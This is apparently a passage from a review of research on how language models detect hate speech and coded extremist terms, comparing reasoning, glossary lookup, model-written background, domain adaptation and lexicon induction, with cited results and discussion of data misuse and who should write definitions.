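Kruk and colleagues' models improved by 5 to 10 points when asked for reasons. *Tool-MCoT* (2026) describes a meme classifier that labelled a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur as racist and missed a reference to a Nazi crematorium. With reasoning and extra information from a software tool, it got both right. These are only two examples, and the tool's information may explain most of the improvement, at least for the crematorium reference.

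Reasoning made two models worse at moderation in *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which posts can break several rules at once and the rules can change. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.1's thinking mode lowered its F1, averaged over the categories, from 0.57 to 0.47, and GLM-4.5 also did worse. *GMP* suggests that long reasoning led the models away from the literal wording of explicit rules, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Both models are also more than a year old.

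Model size may also affect whether reasoning helps. In *Profanity as a cue*, a conference paper from March 2026, Ye, Song and colleagues compared direct answers with short chains of thought in four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether swearing led the models to label non-hateful text as hateful, such as a complaint about a late train. Reasoning reduced these errors mainly in the larger models and often increased them in the smaller ones. In a separate test in several languages, reasoning had mixed effects when the prompt had no worked examples, and generally made the models worse at recognising hateful posts when the prompt included them.

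The prompt may have caused some of the trouble. It had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful, which draws attention to the feature that misleads them. It also limited their reasoning to two or three sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason at length.

A model can moderate reasonably well without writing out its reasoning. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice, a score or a probability. Jev was competitive with specialised moderation systems on five benchmarks, while Laya was less consistent. The results don't show whether Jev would do better with a chain of thought.

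The length of a model's reasoning may be useful even where the reasoning itself doesn't help. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more. The models chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where each reasoned least, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth where each reasoned most, where chance agreement would be 50%.

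The harder pairs caused both the long reasoning and the disagreement, so the disagreement isn't evidence that the extra reasoning made the models worse. The pairs also had no correct answer, so Davidson leaves open whether more reasoning improves decisions. He suggests treating long reasoning as a sign that a person should review the post.

That would probably work better for difficult judgements than for knowledge gaps. A model that takes "cosmopolitan" literally has no dilemma to reason about, so it may answer quickly and wrongly. Davidson's experiment didn't test this because its posts used openly offensive words.

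### Why reasoning can decode "heightmog" but not "KLASP"

A model can use reasoning to combine information it already has. If it has learned that "-mog" means to outdo another man, it can work out what "heightmog" means and check the guess against the post. The parts can combine in only a few ways, and most of the wrong ones make no sense in the sentence.

Reasoning can also help with a number code such as "88", since a model can count through the alphabet to get "HH" and connect the initials with a slogan it almost certainly knows.

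A model can infer much less from "KLASP", the acronym for a Klan motto. Suppose only 100 words were plausible for each of the five letters. That would allow 100⁵, or 10 billion, expansions. If grammar and the subject of the post ruled out all but one in a million, 10,000 would remain. More reasoning might produce a more convincing motto than Llama's wrong answer, but not necessarily the Klan's.

Longer reasoning could still help if the phrase an acronym stands for was in the model's training data but the model failed to recall it the first time. A multiple-choice question can check this, as it can for refusals. A model that does no better than chance over many such acronyms needs outside information, such as a glossary.

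When a post contains little besides the acronym, a model without that information can at most detect that its answer is a guess and send the post to someone who might know.

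## Supplying the missing knowledge

If a model can't expand the acronym "KLASP", an operator can add its meaning to the prompt whenever it appears, or train the model further on text by people who use it. The first method works only for words that somebody has already noticed and defined.

### Looking a term up

The simplest system searches each post for words in a glossary and adds the definitions of any it finds to the prompt. The model then uses those definitions to judge the post. Engineers call this kind of lookup *retrieval*.

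Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built such a system for English, French and Greek. They began with Wiktionary entries labelled with terms such as "derogatory" or "offensive", 11,310 of them in English. Claude Sonnet 3.7 removed the terms that don't demean a particular group, which left 3,904. It then wrote a description of each remaining term, covering both its innocent and offensive meanings. Two legal experts checked a tenth of the English and French entries and were satisfied with over 90% of those.

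The software reduces each word in a post to its dictionary form, so that plurals and past tenses still match, and looks for listed terms. The model then reads the post with the term's description and decides whether the writer used the term offensively. In a separate prompt without the vocabulary, the model decides whether the post attacks people for who they are. The system flags the post if either answer is yes.

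The researchers tested it on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three people. The first figure in each pair is for the separate prompt alone, and the second is for the whole system:

| Language and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 93% → 92% | 76% → 89% | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| English, small Llama-based model | 87% → 82% | 78% → 82% | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% → 96% | 86% → 91% | 0.91 → 0.93 |
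| French, small Llama-based model | 93% → 92% | 53% → 73% | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 76% → 75% | 87% → 92% | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Greek, small Llama-based model | 85% → 82% | 75% → 86% | 0.80 → 0.84 |

Recall rose every time, usually with little loss of precision. Claude caught only 29% of the hateful English tweets through the vocabulary, but the separate prompt had missed nearly half of the tweets caught this way.

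Some of this gain probably didn't come from added knowledge. The study counts "don't be such a sissy", said to a friend, as hate speech because the word itself demeans gay people. The separate prompt asked mainly about attacks on people, so Claude may have recognized the slur but applied a narrower definition of hate speech. When Liartis and colleagues told it to look for derogatory terms too, it improved slightly but still did worse than the full system. The remaining difference may come from the descriptions or from asking about one word at a time.

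A glossary can't help with words or meanings it lacks. In Okatsu and colleagues' study, Wiktionary lacked meanings needed to understand most of the difficult Discord messages. A vocabulary of terms that demean groups would presumably also leave out "roping", because it names an act.

It is also better to give the model only the definitions of terms that appear in the text than to give it the whole glossary. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) tested four small models on Reddit comments, using slang glossaries compiled by each board's moderators. For example, "ASOS" in one fan community means the novel *A Storm of Swords*. When the prompt contained one term and its definition, the best model had an F1 of 93% for deciding whether the comment used the term in that sense. With the full glossary in the prompt, its F1 fell to 84%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 63%.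 The models often added commentary to their answers when the prompt was long. The study didn't test the models without definitions, so it can't show how much the definitions helped.

### Background written by a model

A lookup can also fetch the wrong meaning. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) used an entity linker, which matches names in a text to Wikipedia articles, on a tweet about a report that Donald Trump had sought visas for at least 1,100 foreign workers. The linker returned the definition of a trump card, then the fact that the United States is a country mainly in North America.

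They also prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash for background on the whole tweet. According to its output, Trump's businesses had used temporary work visas, and critics contrasted this with what he said about immigration and American jobs.

The linker had trouble with uncapitalised names, which are common on Twitter. It found something to link in only 45% of the 21,480 tweets. In a sample of 100, it made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed 28 names.

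Brook and Markov gave each kind of background to a small classifier along with the post. They tested it on tweets from hate groups' accounts and on memes, half of them misogynous. These are the F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless posts:

| Background | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia, through the entity linker | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge | 0.74 | 0.80 |
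| Written by Gemini | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| No classifier; Gemini judges the post itself | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The linker did poorly, even though an earlier researcher had reported a 10-point gain from the same method. The background that Gemini supplied helped most when the system encoded it separately from the tweet. When Gemini rewrote the tweet to include the background, F1 fell to 0.71, below the score with no background.

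Even the best version introduced new errors. Among roughly 4,300 test tweets, the classifier missed 158 hateful ones that it had caught without the background, and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had previously passed. One of the harmless tweets warned people against becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement. The background correctly described the movement as white nationalist, and the classifier then flagged the warning. One of the newly missed tweets was "yes kill all christians", even though its background noted that many definitions count such calls as hate speech.

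Gemini could help because it had information the classifier lacked. A model can't fill its own knowledge gaps this way. If Llama 3.3 had written the background for the Klan post, it might have given the classifier its invented expansion of "KLASP". Gemini made a similar mistake with a meme about Bill Cosby. It misidentified him as a character in another sitcom and missed the reference to drugging and sexual assault, and the classifier allowed the meme. Glossaries contain mistakes too, but once an editor corrects an entry, the correction applies to every later post.

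Replacing an old classifier may work better than giving it background knowledge. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used an uncensored version of Llama 2 to write background for a classifier based on BERT. This background, combined with information about each tweet's emotional tone, helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned newer, larger models on the labelled posts alone. On a different dataset from the one used in training, these models had F1 scores up to 20 points higher than the best earlier methods.

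### Further training on forum posts

*Domain adaptation* teaches a model a community's language without a glossary. De Kock and colleagues took XLM-T, a small model already trained on tweets, and trained it further on about 9 million posts from each of the two forums they studied. Software hides some words in each post and the model learns to predict them from the rest, so nobody has to label the posts.

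They then fine-tuned the model on labelled English texts from another collection, which mostly represents jihadist and alt-right views. In one task, the model rated how urgently a text called for intervention, on a five-point scale. In the other, it assigned one of six levels of radicalisation. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the categories and over five runs:

| Further training on | Call for action | Radicalisation level |
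|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |

The largest gains came when the model learned a related task at the same time. Training on both forums raised the call-for-action score by 4.4 points when the model also learned to pick out names. Training on Incels raised the radicalisation score by 5.2 points when it also learned to predict the writer's ideology.

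Surprisingly, training on incel posts helped with texts from jihadists and the alt-right. De Kock and colleagues think, plausibly, that radical communities share some features of language. But incels rarely use jihadist vocabulary, so much of the gain must have come from something other than vocabulary, perhaps the style of angry forum posts. Training another copy of the model on 9 million posts from a football forum would help show whether extremist text was necessary.

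Results on a separate hate speech dataset fit a vocabulary explanation better. Training on Stormfront improved the detection of abuse aimed at immigrants, and training on Incels improved the detection of misogyny. But these gains could also reflect familiarity with the topic, and none of the tests checked whether the model had learned what "roping" means.

Domain adaptation is also harder to maintain than a glossary. A moderator can add a new word to a glossary in minutes, whereas the model needs enough posts containing the word and another round of training. If it learns the wrong meaning, nobody can correct it by editing an entry. For a model that accepts long prompts, supplying a few example posts may be easier, since ten of them were enough for Llama 3.3 to define most incel terms.

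### Searching for new terms

Someone still has to notice a new word before it can go into a glossary. *Lexicon induction* speeds up the search by ranking words by how typical they are of a community.

De Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, applied it to the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-women communities that includes incels. She used over 4 million Reddit posts from April to December 2018. For each month, her software builds a table with a row for every user and a column for every word. Each cell contains

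$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(j\mid i)}{P(j)}\right)$$

where $P(j\mid i)$ is how often user $i$ uses word $j$, and $P(j)$ is how often the word appears in 40 million general Reddit posts. A high value means that the user says the word unusually often.

The software then compresses the table by giving every user and every word a list of 100 numbers, chosen so that multiplying a user's list by a word's list roughly reproduces the cell. A word can therefore score well for someone who has never used it, if similar people do. Finally, the software sorts the users into five clusters and scores each word by

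$$r(j,t)=\max_n\ \bar u_{n,t}\cdot w_{j,t}$$

where $\bar u_{n,t}$ is the average list for cluster $n$ in month $t$, and $w_{j,t}$ is the word's list. It keeps the highest score from any month. Because the formula takes the maximum, a word used heavily by one cluster can rank highly even if everyone else ignores it.

De Kock tested the ranking on 1,803 words, of which 944 were in-group terms. She measured average precision, which is high when the in-group terms are near the top of the list. Her method scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the best older method and 0.52 for a random order. When she averaged all users together instead of clustering them, the score fell to 0.63. The work produced a lexicon of 455 new terms.

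The method gives each word a single score, so it can't separate the two senses of "soy". It is better suited to coinages such as "foid" than to dogwhistles.

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) created a benchmark for finding dogwhistles. A system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dogwhistles in it, and has to find the rest. Three existing methods did very badly. Their own system, EarShot, converts every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each post that contains a known dogwhistle, it then finds the post with the closest meaning. In one version, a language model reads these matches and lists any dogwhistles. In the other, a filter (a hate speech classifier or a language model) discards matches that look harmless, and software extracts keywords from the rest.

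The table shows the precision and recall of the best setting for each version:

| Posts | Language model lists terms | Filter and keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 16,000 posts, all with a dogwhistle | 20.3% / 56.3% | 14.9% / 13.5% |
| Gab, a site popular with the far right, 300,000 posts | 3.0% / 13.6% | 14.8% / 1.7% |
| Twitter, 7 million posts | 0.9% / 60.3% | 10.0% / 1.5% |

The Twitter percentages imply 136 terms to find. The language model's list of about 8,700 candidates included 82 of them, and the filter version's list of 20 included two. The task would be even harder in real conditions, because the researchers had made sure that a seventh of these tweets contained a term from their glossary.

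The filter can miss dogwhistles because they are designed to look harmless. On Gab, the filter version mostly found explicit slurs. EarShot also missed emojis, ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and many recent terms, which is a serious problem for a system meant to find new dogwhistles.

The precision figures are somewhat too low, because the benchmark counts a real dogwhistle as an error if the glossary doesn't include it. Sasse and colleagues read the output and found several such dogwhistles, including "Wakanda", the fictional African country in *Black Panther*, which a Gab user had substituted for a racial slur. They found none in the Twitter results. EarShot used small language models that are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

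### Why experts still check the candidates

Sasse and colleagues also report "oligarchy" as a new dogwhistle. They found it in a post about the "deep state", a phrase that often implies a Jewish conspiracy. But most people who write "oligarchy" mean rule by a few, and a moderator who treated it as antisemitic code would flag many posts about Russia. Software can find words that appear near known dogwhistles, but someone has to read the posts to see whether the writers are using those words as code.

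De Kock and colleagues used lexicon induction to choose the 3,050 candidate words from each of their forums. Their experts rejected most of them, partly because the researchers deliberately set a low threshold to include both words the experts would accept and words they would reject. The experts were doctoral researchers paid $37 an hour, so if each word took a minute, checking one forum would have cost about $1,900. The work can also cause psychological harm, since it involves repeatedly reading violent or hateful posts.

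A language model would be cheaper, but its answers can depend heavily on the prompt. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) used a small Qwen model to help build a lexicon of words that have both harmless and hateful senses. The researchers gave the model the definitions of 2,503 words, without the words themselves, and asked whether each word had at least one offensive meaning and one inoffensive meaning. Its answer was yes for 522 words, and for 2,427 when the prompt also included worked examples and quotations. The second result may be more accurate, because Wiktionary's labels had already indicated that all 2,503 words had both kinds of meaning, but the researchers wanted a stricter filter and used the first.

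### Old lists and innocent words

Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from nine published lists of abusive language. After they removed plurals, very short words and anything without a suitable Wiktionary entry, 6,696 words remained. They showed Qwen the 2,503 (37%) that also have a neutral sense, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". A filter that removed every post containing a listed word would delete weather reports and advice about tools. A glossary causes fewer such mistakes if its entries include the neutral senses and the model can choose them.

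Some lists are even broader. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, an October 2026 study of Reddit, classes "foreigner" and "high iq" as dogwhistles about Asian people. Such a broad list may be reasonable for collecting posts to study, but a moderation system that used it would need to be very good at recognising ordinary uses of these terms.

Lists also go out of date because updating them is expensive. De Kock mentions a study of pro-ISIS language that relied on a seven-year-old lexicon. Most old entries may still be correct, however. Over the nine months she examined, the use of manosphere terms changed less than the use of ordinary words of similar frequency.

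### Keeping the material from being misused

Posts that train a model to recognise extremist language could also train one to write it. De Kock and colleagues also worry that others could use their data and models for unjust profiling, or to prosecute people for things they haven't yet done. They share the material only with verified researchers who agree to use it responsibly. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* prints its dogwhistles but provides its slurs only on request.

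Because of these restrictions, a small platform may be unable to get the lists, and outsiders can't easily correct them. Restricting millions of forum posts is easier to justify than restricting a glossary based on Wiktionary, which anyone can already read. Liartis and colleagues made their vocabularies public. But a platform may want to keep its own list private, as Twitch does.

Sasse and colleagues warn that a system that searches for new codes, like EarShot, could expose coded language that protects activists or marginalised groups, and could mistake minority dialects for dogwhistles. They recommend that people review its output.

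### Who should write the definitions

A community's members usually know best what they mean by a word. Reddit moderators compiled the glossaries that Wang, Underwood and Sun used, and de Kock took 189 words from an incel wiki. But an incel might define "foid" as "woman", which identifies the target but leaves out the contempt. The people a word targets can better judge whether it demeans them, so a good glossary entry for a slur may need definitions from both groups.

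Even members of the targeted group may disagree about a reclaimed slur, as Chance and colleagues' annotators did about the n-word. A glossary entry could record that some members use the word among themselves and others object to it. The platform should then decide whether to allow the word and put that decision in a published policy. If the entry simply labels the word hateful, its writer has made the decision where users can't see it.

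A bad definition may be hard to detect from the model's answers. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave models definitions of toxicity that didn't match the labels the models were supposed to reproduce. The models' verdicts shifted, but their reported confidence stayed the same. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the resulting errors.

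Good definitions didn't always help either. Across nine models, adding the right definition, worked examples or automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors they made without them. High-confidence errors were especially hard to correct. The definitions were of toxicity, for which the models had already learned a strong interpretation, so defining an unfamiliar term such as "KLASP" might work better.

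Before adding an entry, an operator can test the model with and without it on posts that contain the word, including harmless posts, and compare the answers with labels from the people the word targets. If those people are evenly split over a post, no definition can make the model's answer match all their labels.
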